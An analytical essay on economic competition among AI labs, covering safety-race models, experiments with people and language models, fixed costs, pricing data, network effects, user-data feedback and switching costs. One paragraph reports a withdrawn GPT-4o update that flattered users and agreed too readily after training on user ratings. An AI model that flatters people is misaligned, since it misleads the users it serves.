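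### Customers today and a prize later

Labs may compete for customers and for a final prize at the same time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models both. Labs race to complete a set number of steps and earn money from the market in every round. A lab can work safely at a speed of 1, or skip its precautions and work at a speed of 1.5. The first lab to finish also wins a large prize, but an unsafe lab may have a setback and lose everything it has earned.

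In the main example, two labs divide a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, which is the Tullock formula with an *r* of 1. Each safe lab spends 1 per round on safety. Two safe labs make 1 each per round, and two unsafe labs make 2 each. If only one lab is unsafe, it makes 2.4 and the safe lab makes 0.6.

The researchers simulated 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. Some always play safe, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. The final prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, far more than the market income, and unsafe play takes over unless the risk of a setback is very high. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe play dominates the short race, while safe strategies dominate the long one. A distant prize therefore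 matters less to a lab that earns a good income from the market in the meantime.

In the short race, an unsafe race ends 1.5 times as fast. Counting earnings per round, the players as a group therefore do better to be safe once the risk of a setback is above 33%, but safe play spreads only once the risk is above 78%. The second threshold comes from adding up a player's winnings against one safe and one unsafe opponent. A safe player wins half the prize from the safe opponent and nothing from the unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. If it avoids a setback, an unsafe player wins the whole prize from the safe opponent and half from the unsafe one. It wins these 1.5 prizes 1.5 times as fast, which makes 2.25. The unsafe player is therefore ahead unless its chance of avoiding a setback is below 0.5/2.25, or 22%.

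If the two labs also divided the final prize in proportion to speed when the faster one finished, an unsafe lab would get 60% and a safe one 40%. The same calculation then gives 1.65 for the unsafe player and 1.1 for the safe one, and the threshold falls from 78% to 33%. Safe play would then spread whenever it was better for the players as a group. Paying by share makes a large difference here because it replaces an infinite *r* with an *r* of 1.

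Han and colleagues also warn that regulation can do damage, because in some cases developers would earn more on average by taking more risks, for instance in a long race where setbacks are unlikely. But this average counts only the developers' income. If the setback is a leak of dangerous software rather than a failed product, the public would want a much lower risk than the developers do.

### People and language models in the same race

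Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play this game online for money. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development, with the market payoffs above. After at least five rounds, the player who had advanced further won 100 units, but then risked losing everything. The risk for a winner who had always played unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower for one who had played unsafe less often.

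Players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). The difference between the 10% group and the other two was about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved.

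The prize rule gave the many people who took risks in the 90% group a good reason to do so. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always plays safe. An opponent who plays unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize of 100, with only a 10% chance of losing it. Two safe players would each earn only 9 units of market income over those nine rounds. So the experiment mostly shows how people behave in a prize race. Every group had the same prize rule, so we can't tell from it whether sharing the prize would have made people more careful.

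The opponent's last move affected players' choices more than the maximum risk did. For a player who had played safe in the previous round and was in an average position, an unsafe move by the opponent in that round raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Being further ahead made players more careful if both had just played safe, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. If the patterns hold for companies, one careless lab could make others careless even in a market where every company earns enough to survive.

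*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports how language models played the same race. Over the first five rounds, seven models chose unsafe development between 17% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% for people. The researchers recorded 60 sets of choices for each model. They also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with more competitors, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

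These models are not reliable stand-ins for company boards. Pham and colleagues tested how well another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling a model that the head of its company was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An instruction in the prompt could therefore matter more than the incentives the game was meant to test.

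## Fixed costs, falling prices and the number of labs a market can hold

The contest models mostly take the number of labs as given. In a real market, that number depends on how many labs can recover their upfront costs.

### Costs before and after the first sale

Korinek and Vipra split the fixed cost of training into pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training produces a general model from a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning adapts that model to a particular job, such as giving health advice, and adds a smaller fixed cost for each job.

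The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens written by its GPT-4o model, probably close to what the computing cost it. A lab that spends $130 million on training has to recover $10 per million tokens if it sells 13 trillion tokens, but only $1 if it sells 130 trillion. This is an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, edit an essay and plan a holiday. A lab that sells only a legal model has to recover its pre-training costs from lawyers.

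These advantages of size favour one or two large labs. The market seemed to fit that pattern when Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 well ahead. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7%. In their November 2024 version, Korinek and Vipra instead describe fierce competition. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Training had meanwhile become more expensive, so high fixed costs evidently didn't keep out rivals with enough money.

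Korinek and Vipra still think rising costs push the market towards monopoly. Spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. If the Gemini Ultra figure kept growing at that rate, one training run would cost about $4 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. They point out that this growth must eventually slow, since no industry can outgrow the economy forever. The market also grows as models improve, and they leave open whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

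### How many labs can cover their fixed costs

Suppose customers spend a constant total, *S*, on AI each year, and *N* identical labs each decide how many tokens to sell. If a lab sells *q* tokens out of a total of *Q*, the price is S/Q and the lab's profit before fixed costs is

S·q/Q − c·q

where *c* is the computing cost per token. This is the Tullock contest with an *r* of 1, except that the lab spends its money on computing rather than on improving its product. By the earlier formula, each lab therefore spends S(N−1)/N² on computing. Its revenue is S/N, so it has S/N² left to pay for training and research. If these fixed costs are *F* a year, labs can keep entering until S/N² falls to *F*, which happens when

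N = √(S/F)

Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is $400 billion a year and *F* is $40 billion. For scale, the Atlanta Fed (2026) estimated that US private firms would invest roughly $280 billion in AI in 2026, but that includes all their AI spending, not only what they pay for models.

| Customers' spending, *S* | Fixed cost per lab, *F* | √(S/F) | Labs that can survive | Profit per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
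| $400 billion | $40 billion | 3.2 | 3 | $4.4 billion |
| $800 billion | $40 billion | 4.5 | 4 | $10 billion |
| $800 billion | $80 billion | 3.2 | 3 | $8.9 billion |
| $1,600 billion | $40 billion | 6.3 | 6 | $4.4 billion |

In the top row, a fourth lab would leave each lab with $25 billion to cover $40 billion of fixed costs. If the market and the fixed cost both double, there is still no room for another lab. Even if the fixed cost stays the same, the market has to quadruple to hold twice as many labs, because each new lab lowers the price as well as taking customers.

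The calculation also bears on mergers, which some of the prize-race models favour because they pool resources. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, explains that a merger without efficiency gains raises prices at first, but this attracts new firms until prices return to their old level. If two of the three labs merged, there would be room for a third again, though an entrant able to spend $40 billion a year might take a while to appear.

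### When labs choose their own fixed costs

So far *F* has been a given, like the cost of a factory. But a lab chooses how much to spend on training, and it may spend more because the market has grown. John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is "sunk" because a firm cannot recover it if it leaves the market, and "endogenous" because it results from competition. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examined the idea in twenty food and drink markets across six countries.

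*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) works through an example of Sutton's model. While the market is small, firms don't invest in quality, and their number grows with the square root of market size. Once the market has room for about three firms, they start outspending each other on research or advertising. As the market grows further, the number of firms slowly falls and, by the model's formulas, approaches 2.6.

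Polo presents a simpler version that uses the Tullock formula. If *M* is what customers spend after subtracting computing costs, each lab makes a profit of

M/N − r(N−1)M/N² − F

The middle term is what the lab spends on winning customers, and it grows in proportion to the market. *F* now covers only the unavoidable costs of entry. With an *F* of $10 billion, the number of labs that can survive is:

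| Share sensitivity, *r* | *M* = $100 billion | *M* = $400 billion | *M* = $1,600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When *r* is above 1, the earlier limit on *r* also caps the number of labs at r/(r−1), which is 5 when *r* is 1.25. So if customers respond strongly to small improvements, the market stays concentrated even when it is very large.

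Customers may still be better off. In Ford and Stern's example, prices rise somewhat once firms start to escalate, but quality rises faster, so buyers get more for each dollar. This measure ignores harm to third parties, so a more capable model would count as a pure improvement even if it were also more useful to criminals.

### Selling on price alone

Fewer labs can survive if customers see the models as identical and buy only the cheapest. Korinek and Vipra compared the market of 2024 to this case, which economists call Bertrand competition. If two labs offer identical models, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until it covers only the cost of computing. Neither lab can then pay for training, and one eventually leaves. Polo argues more generally that, for the same fixed costs, tougher competition leads to fewer firms.

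*Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) finds that a slight lead in capability lets a lab set a price its rivals can't match and take the whole market. Suppose computing costs $1 per million tokens for both labs, and customers value the leader's tokens at 10 cents more than its rival's. The leader can charge just under $1.10, and the rival would have to sell at a loss to win any customers. But in a $400 billion market, the leader would make only about $36 billion before fixed costs. If its fixed costs are $40 billion, even the leader loses money until its rival leaves and it can raise its price.

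### What has happened to prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on prices. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models through one interface, and from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The OpenRouter data cover prices from July 2023 and usage from January 2025. The Azure data show each customer company's daily use from July 2023 to June 2025.

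Neither source covers people chatting with ChatGPT or companies that buy directly from the labs. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and nearly half of its recent traffic was programming. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but during the study Azure offered few widely used models other than OpenAI's. A later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2026) uses only the OpenRouter data.

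The price of a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. For comparison, long-distance phone calls became 90% cheaper over 15 years after deregulation in the 1990s, according to a text quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. That text gives three reasons for the fall in AI prices: models need less computation to reach the same level, chips and the software that runs them have improved, and sellers compete.

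Most customers probably saved less than the thousandfold fall in prices implies. That figure tracks the price of the cheapest model with a given benchmark score, and a cheap model can match GPT-4's score without being as useful. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, puts the fall at around 90% in the first 16 months, a pace that would lower prices only about thirtyfold in two years.

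The average price customers paid hardly changed in 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens for the text they sent and between about $2 and $4 for the text they received. Customers used falling prices to move to better models instead of saving money. The score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year.

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and again in December. (The paper's introduction puts their share below 30% throughout, but its data show a share of 45% in August.) Customers may distrust open-weight models or want better support, or the benchmarks may miss some of what makes a model useful.

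Competition also differs between open and closed models. In an average week, weighted by use, 10.5% of open-weight prices changed, compared with 0.9% of closed ones. When Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, it charged nearly the same price for a better model. This looks more like Sutton's escalation than a price war. The price war is mainly among the companies that host open-weight models. The number of these hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 in about a year, and they can enter cheaply because somebody else has paid for the training. Developers of closed models pay for their own training, and their number stayed at ten from April to December 2025.

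### How strongly buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. They compared companies hosting the same open-weight model, so differences between models couldn't distort the result. Their preferred estimate is −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. The margin of error also includes a fall in revenue.

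That response is much weaker than in pure Bertrand competition, where the cheaper host of an identical model would take every customer. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers may take longer than a few days to notice a lower price. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, so part of the response is automated.

The estimate compares only hosts of the same model, so it is weak evidence of how readily customers move from Claude to Gemini. It also doesn't show how much total use would grow if every seller cut its price. Demirer and colleagues expect that response to be much smaller, because a host that cuts its price alone draws most of its new use from other hosts. The square-root rule holds total spending constant, which implies a market-wide price elasticity of exactly −1. If the elasticity were −0.5, halving every price would raise use by only 41%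 and cut spending from $400 billion to $283 billion. In the longer run, cheaper AI may attract enough new uses to increase spending.

### The price of a token and the cost of a task

Customers pay by the token but want finished work, and the price of a finished task can rise even as tokens get cheaper. A 1,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens costs one cent. Suppose an AI agent spends an hour fixing a program and generates 500,000 tokens at $3 per million. That costs $1.50, or 150 times as much, although each token is 70% cheaper. The customer may still be happy to pay it if a programmer would have charged $100.

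Long tasks let customers' spending grow as prices fall, so the market can support more labs. Long tasks also make computing a larger part of a lab's costs, so revenue growth alone doesn't show how much the lab has left for training its next model.

### Who pays for the losses

Several labs may be able to coexist today only because investors are paying for some of them. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion that October. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's losses were still mounting in 2026. Labs' pricing for software developers also suggests that they are putting growth first. According to TSE, a seller would charge a simple price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount, to maximise the total value of its service rather than its profit.

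A loss doesn't by itself show that a lab is unsustainable. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and brings in $10 billion the next year after computing costs, while the lab spends $15 billion training its successor. The lab reports a loss of $5 billion in that second year, although its first model earned back twice its cost. But the successor has to earn back its cost quickly too, because customers soon move on to newer models, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

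Investors may also knowingly fund more labs than the market can hold. In the $400 billion example, four labs lose $15 billion a year each, but if one leaves the market, the other three make $4.4 billion a year each. At a 10% discount rate, a lab certain to survive could justify two years of such losses but not three. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar pattern among earlier digital platforms, many of which lost money for years in the hope of being among the few left. They suggest that rising costs contributed to the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the founders or staff of three smaller AI companies, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai.

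Some labs depend more on outside investors than others. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising income, so it could outlast a better lab that relies entirely on AI revenue and investors' willingness to keep funding it.

### Safety spending when margins are thin

Some safety work is a fixed cost, such as testing a model before release, and some recurs with every request, such as scanning for attempts to build a weapon. In the example with three labs, suppose scanning raises one lab's computing costs by 10%. If its rivals don't scan, its share falls from 33% to 29% and its profit of $4.4 billion becomes a loss of about $6.3 billion, which it might not survive. If a common rule makes all three scan, the price rises by 10%, customers spend the same total on fewer tokens, and each lab still makes $4.4 billion.

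If a rule instead raised every lab's fixed costs by requiring another $5 billion a year of testing, three labs would no longer cover their costs and one would leave. The remaining two would each make $55 billion and could afford far more testing than the rule required.

A lab that is losing money may also take more risks, because it has less to lose. If an accident does $300 billion of damage and the lab has only $10 billion left, its owners can lose at most that much, whatever a court orders. A profitable lab with $100 billion to lose would bear ten times as much of the loss.

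## Network effects and learning from user data

A lab that has fallen behind can buy more chips and hire more researchers, but it can't buy its rival's users. If having more users makes a product better, the leader keeps an advantage even after rivals match its technology. Three different mechanisms can produce this advantage, though people often call all of them network effects.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct network effects, where users benefit from each other, from indirect ones, where users benefit from what other users attract, such as more software for a popular computer. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, contrasts network effects with data feedback, where people's use of a product produces data that improve it. For example, Google Maps predicts traffic better when more drivers use it.

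The mechanisms also differ when customers leave. A telephone network immediately becomes less useful, but an AI model keeps the improvements gained from their data.

| | Chatbot | Coding agent | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct network effect | Colleagues share chats and projects | A team shares instructions and unfinished work | Almost none |
| Indirect network effect | Other companies build apps for it, and advertising pays for free use | Toolmakers connect their software to it | Developers publish code and advice for it |
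| Data feedback | Ratings and follow-up questions show which answers helped | Programmers keep or reject its code | Failed requests reveal weaknesses, if customers let the lab see them |

The direct network effects are mostly local. A company of 50 people gains from having everyone in one shared workspace, but it gains little more if the supplier has 60% of the world market rather than 10%. Hagiu argues that a platform is easier to displace when people use it only with people they already know, because they can agree to move together. Shared workspaces may therefore help a lab keep its existing customers without helping it much to win new ones.

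Indirect network effects could be stronger. When OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, Hagiu thought it might give the company network effects as well as data feedback. In October 2025, OpenAI let other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT. But it based these apps on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A company that uses the protocol to connect its database to Claude can connect it to a rival's model with little extra work.

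Advertising creates a weaker network effect. More users attract more advertisers, but few people choose a chatbot for its advertisements. Users gain only if the lab spends the advertising revenue on a better free service.

### How a market tips

Suppose two equally good chatbots, A and B, cost the same. Each is worth an extra $20 a month to a user if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer people do. Users' personal preferences are spread evenly from $10 a month in favour of A to $10 a month in favour of B.

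If people expect A to have 60% of users, A's network is worth $12 to each user and B's is worth $8. Everyone chooses A except those who prefer B by more than $4, so A gets 70%. Once people expect 70%, A gets 90%, and then everyone, a process economists call tipping. If people had expected B to have 60%, B would have taken the whole market instead. An even split is also possible, but any small disturbance upsets it.

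If a full network were worth only $5, and people expected A to have a 60% share, A would get only 55%, and the market would return to an even split. The market tips only when the network matters more to people than their differences in taste.

Network effects raise share sensitivity even in a market that doesn't tip. In the $5 case, a quality lead worth $1 a month eventually gives A 60% of users, compared with 55% without a network effect. In the $20 case, once everyone uses A, B wins no users with a quality lead of up to $10, but eventually wins the whole market with a larger one. Lead persistence in this case is very high until a rival is much better.

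Katz and Shapiro built a more general model in which firms choose how much to sell and customers' expectations must prove correct. A firm can become dominant simply because customers expect it to. Strong network effects can limit the number of sellers, much as high fixed costs do, but in this model any number of firms can survive if customers expect them to. If a market can cover the training costs of only three AI labs, however, a fourth can't survive even if customers expect it to.

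If the chatbots are compatible, so that every outside tool works with both, users get the full $20 whichever they choose, and the market goes back to an even split. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while smaller firms tend to favour it. Anthropic, which had far fewer chatbot users than OpenAI, published the open standard, which fits their theory. OpenAI's decision to adopt it fits less well, but OpenAI may have had too few outside tools of its own to make protecting them worthwhile.

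Chance can also determine the winner. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models customers who arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Suppose half of them prefer A by $10 and half prefer B by $10, and every earlier customer adds $1 to a technology's value. At first, customers choose the technology they prefer. But once A is more than ten customers ahead, everyone chooses A from then on, even those who prefer B. With these numbers, one technology locks in the market after 121 customers on average, and each is equally likely to win. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) emphasises that the winner need not be the better technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

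In Arthur's 1983 model, customers choose a technology once and keep it, whereas chatbot users can switch next month. Nobody owns the technologies in the model, so nobody can cut the price of the losing one to save it. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, which suggests that the AI market as a whole has no lock-in as strong as the model's.

### Learning from customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent, *I*, and an entrant, *E*, that compete on price. Customers value each product at *s + f(N)*, where *s* is its value without any customer data and *f(N)* is what the firm has added by learning from *N* earlier periods of sales. The cheaper product, after allowing for quality, wins every customer in that period. The entrant wins if

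s_E − s_I ≥ (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)]

The sum runs over all future periods, *j* = 0, 1, 2, ..., and *δ* is today's value of a dollar received next period. The right-hand side is the incumbent's average advantage from data, calculated as if each firm kept winning and learning. This advantage therefore depends on both what each firm already knows and what it could still learn.

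Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can from user data, which adds $10 to its product's value. The entrant has no data yet but uses data better. Data would add $4 to its product's value after one year of sales, $8 after two and $12 from then on. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the entrant's discounted average is $9.76, so the incumbent wins unless the entrant's product is at least 24 cents better in some other way. If a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, the average is $10.84 and the entrant wins, although its product is $10 worse today. The entrant has to sell at a loss at first, so it needs patient investors as well as a better algorithm.

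In this theoretical model, a firm that wins once keeps winning forever because *s* never changes. At a frontier lab, a new AI model can raise *s* every few months. If the new model is worth $15 more to customers, an average data advantage of $10 won't keep the old leader ahead. Data feedback therefore does little to prolong a lead while new models bring large improvements that don't depend on customer data. Data feedback would matter more if those improvements became smaller.

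Hagiu and Wright use the term across-user learning for cases where each customer's data improves the product for everyone. In within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer. Hagiu's example is a version of ChatGPT customised for one company, which gets better as employees use it but doesn't improve the general model. Like a chatbot's memory of its user, within-user learning gives existing customers a reason to stay but doesn't attract new ones.

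Hagiu and Wright find that, for the same learning curve, learning that ties customers down like this is less profitable than across-user learning. Customers demand a lower price now if they can see that they will be harder to win over later, whereas with across-user learning one person's choice makes no difference to future competition. If customers didn't look ahead, the two kinds of learning would be equally profitable.

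Combining the two kinds of learning can create a real network effect, even when the product is free. Someone who expects to get used to one chatbot would want to pick the one other people will choose, because it will improve the most.

### When more data stops helping

The value of extra data often runs out quickly. *Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives the example of a smart thermostat, which soon learns when its owner likes the house warm, so a rival needs only a little data to be nearly as good. A self-driving car keeps benefiting from more data because it has to cope with rare events such as dust storms, and going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy may determine whether it is safe to use.

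Learning from user data may protect a language model's lead much better in long tasks than in ordinary chat. Suppose ten times as much data halves a model's errors, so that the leader fails at 2% of steps and a follower with a tenth of the data fails at 4%. Someone asking for a recipe would barely notice the difference. But if an agent has to complete 50 steps without an error, the leader succeeds 36% of the time and the follower 13%.

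A training method that needs less data can help either the leading lab or its rival, depending on how much data they already have. If both labs are already learning from agents' work, the method brings them closer to the point where more data adds nothing, and the leader's advantage shrinks. If neither has enough data to benefit yet, the method helps the leader, because the leader will be the first to have enough.

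User data can also go out of date. A rating of a 2023 model's answer is probably little help in training an agent to repair programs today, though the user's question may still be useful. And rivals can copy improvements they can see. Anyone with an account can see a chatbot's answers, and a rival could train on them even if the terms of service forbid it. An agent's intermediate steps are harder to copy if the lab hides them.

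A follower may not need users' data if it can find a substitute. Korinek and Vipra describe models that learn by interacting with themselves or from data generated by other models, and both methods replace data with computing. They cite an estimate from 2024 that about 70% of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. Code is especially suited to these methods because a computer can test whether a program works without asking a customer, which is harder to do for the tone of a letter.

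### What labs do with conversations

Labs have more usable data from consumers than from businesses. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its consumer accounts if users allowed it, and keep that data for up to five years. The change did not apply to business or API customers. OpenAI's policy at the time was to train on consumer conversations unless users opted out, and on business or API data only if customers opted in.

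A lab may learn little from the customers who pay it the most. Anthropic ranked first in September 2026 despite having far fewer consumer users than OpenAI. This is weak evidence that consumer conversations are not decisive, since the two labs differ in many other ways.

Few public measurements show how much user data improves a model. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, using many prompts from its API customers. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was over a hundred times smaller. But contractors, not customers, wrote the example answers and ranked the model's attempts. The result shows that human feedback is very valuable and that a lab without many users can pay for some of it.

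Cursor, a code editor, reported a more direct measurement in September 2025, from a model that learned from whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted a 28% higher proportion of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. That is an improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much better Cursor would be than a rival with half as many users.

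Training on user feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. A lab that competes for users has a reason to train on what users like, even when it isn't good for them.

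### Does feedback keep rivals out?

Competition authorities have taken the danger seriously. Choi and colleagues report that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority thought firms with more users could more easily collect feedback and improve their models. Portugal's authority stressed users' unusual prompts, which developers struggle to anticipate before release. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* lists access to good data among the possible barriers to competition but concludes that it is too early to say how competition will develop.

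*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025) disputes the fear that a few companies could corner the market by controlling data. Hagiu also thinks rivals usually have more ways around a data advantage than around an ordinary network effect, because buying data is easier than acquiring users. He makes an exception for firms with unique customer data, though he considers this rare. He adds that data feedback costs money, since firms have to clean and protect the data and often pay people to review it.

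I find the sceptics more convincing about general chatbots, where public text, contractors and synthetic data can replace much of what users provide. The authorities' concern seems stronger for agents that do specialised work, because a trailing company can't easily buy records of how thousands of accountants corrected tax returns.

Requiring the leader to share its data, an obvious remedy, can hurt customers. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data for free has less reason to sell at a loss to collect its own. The incumbent then faces less competition and can charge more until it shares the data. Customers gain after that, and the total value to customers and firms never falls, but customers can still lose overall. Sharing would also make leads less persistent, which would reduce the reward for releasing a model early to start collecting data.

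## Switching costs, use of several models and automatic routing

Even if every lab had the same data, customers might stay with their current supplier because they would lose too much by switching. Much of that loss would be work they had done themselves.

| What a customer may lose | Example | How the cost is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and chat history | A record that the user is vegetarian and teaches chemistry | Falling, because rivals offer import tools |
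| Tuned prompts | Instructions that a bank spent months wording to suit one model | Connecting a new model is easier, but the bank still has to test it |
| Agent set-ups | Links between an agent and a company's files, tools and approval steps | Rising, as agents take on longer jobs |
| Security approvals | Clearance from a hospital's lawyers and IT staff | High for a new supplier, low for one the hospital already uses |
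| Committed spending | A promise to buy $1 million of service this year | Depends on who sold the contract |

Switching chatbots has become easier. Anthropic lets people paste into Claude what ChatGPT or Gemini has stored about them, which takes less than a minute according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*. PhoneArena's *Google Gemini's new tool threatens to pull users away from ChatGPT* reports that Gemini can also import saved memories and preferences. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store during a campaign to quit ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*, but some of the people who downloaded Claude may have kept ChatGPT.

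Software developers can switch suppliers more easily if they buy through OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues explain that developers otherwise have to connect to each supplier separately and track its prices and outages. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% and lets developers choose a fallback model and the conditions for using it.

Agents make it harder to switch models. A company can test a new model's email summaries in an afternoon, but an agent that handles insurance claims in 40 steps could go wrong at any of them, so testing a new model takes longer. A 2025 survey by the venture capital firm a16z found that increasingly complex AI workflows were raising switching costs.

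*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports the firm's next survey, also describes switching costs as rising. Of Anthropic's customers, 75% had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, while only 46% of OpenAI's had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. Many of OpenAI's other customers kept its older models because they worked well enough. This is weak evidence of loyalty to OpenAI, since GPT-5.2 was at most seven weeks old and Sonnet 4.5 had been available for about four months. It may only show that companies dislike replacing a model that works, even with a newer one from the same lab.

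A cloud spending commitment doesn't always tie a customer to one lab. Microsoft's cloud now sells Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, so a company that has promised to spend $1 million there may be able to switch labs without breaking its contract.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

Switching costs give a seller power over its existing customers. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economic theory, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain that firms therefore compete hard for new customers, with introductory offers and price wars.

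Suppose two identical labs would each spend $10,000 a year to serve a business, and changing labs would cost the business $2,000. In the second year, the lab that has the customer can charge almost $12,000, because its rival would lose money by charging less than $10,000. Both labs expect this, so in the first year they bid the price down to $8,000. Ignoring interest, the business pays about $20,000 over two years, the same as it would without switching costs.

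According to Farrell and Klemperer, competition of this kind can adequately replace ordinary competition and is sometimes even fiercer. But switching costs keep customers from moving when a better supplier appears. If the rival's model becomes worth $1,500 a year more to the business, the business still stays, because moving costs $2,000.

A lab that publishes one price for everybody can't charge newcomers less than existing customers. Suppose it has 100 customers who would pay $12,000, but needs to charge $9,000 to attract new ones. The lower price costs it $300,000 in revenue from existing customers this year. It loses $1,000 on each newcomer this year and makes $2,000 on each next year if the price goes back up, so it needs more than 300 newcomers to make the cut worthwhile. This is a reason to expect low prices while the market grows quickly and higher ones when growth slows.

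Free chatbots and prices that barely cover costs look like the first stage. The second stage, when labs profit from customers' reluctance to leave, is harder to see because closed models have mostly kept their launch prices. A lab could still do this by keeping its price the same while its computing costs fall.

### How many companies use several models

Two sources differ sharply on multi-homing, the use of more than one model. In the Azure data, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. At most of these companies, one model still accounted for more than 90% of use, although at a substantial minority a second model accounted for at least 15%. They think most companies were experimenting rather than choosing different models for different jobs.

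Wang and colleagues surveyed executives at 100 companies with revenue of at least $500 million. In their January 2026 results, 81% of the companies used three or more model families, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%.

Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. The Azure data cover only what a company buys from Azure, which at the time meant mostly OpenAI's models. A company that used GPT-4o there and Claude through Amazon would count as using one model. A company that used GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini would count as using two, although both come from OpenAI. The Azure data could therefore undercount or overcount the companies that buy from several labs.

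The survey counts a model family even if a company is only testing it. More than half of the companies have over 10,000 employees, so one department may use Claude while another uses Gemini. The sample wasn't random and may include too many enthusiastic users of AI. a16z's investment in OpenAI seems unlikely to have led it to exaggerate the use of rival models.

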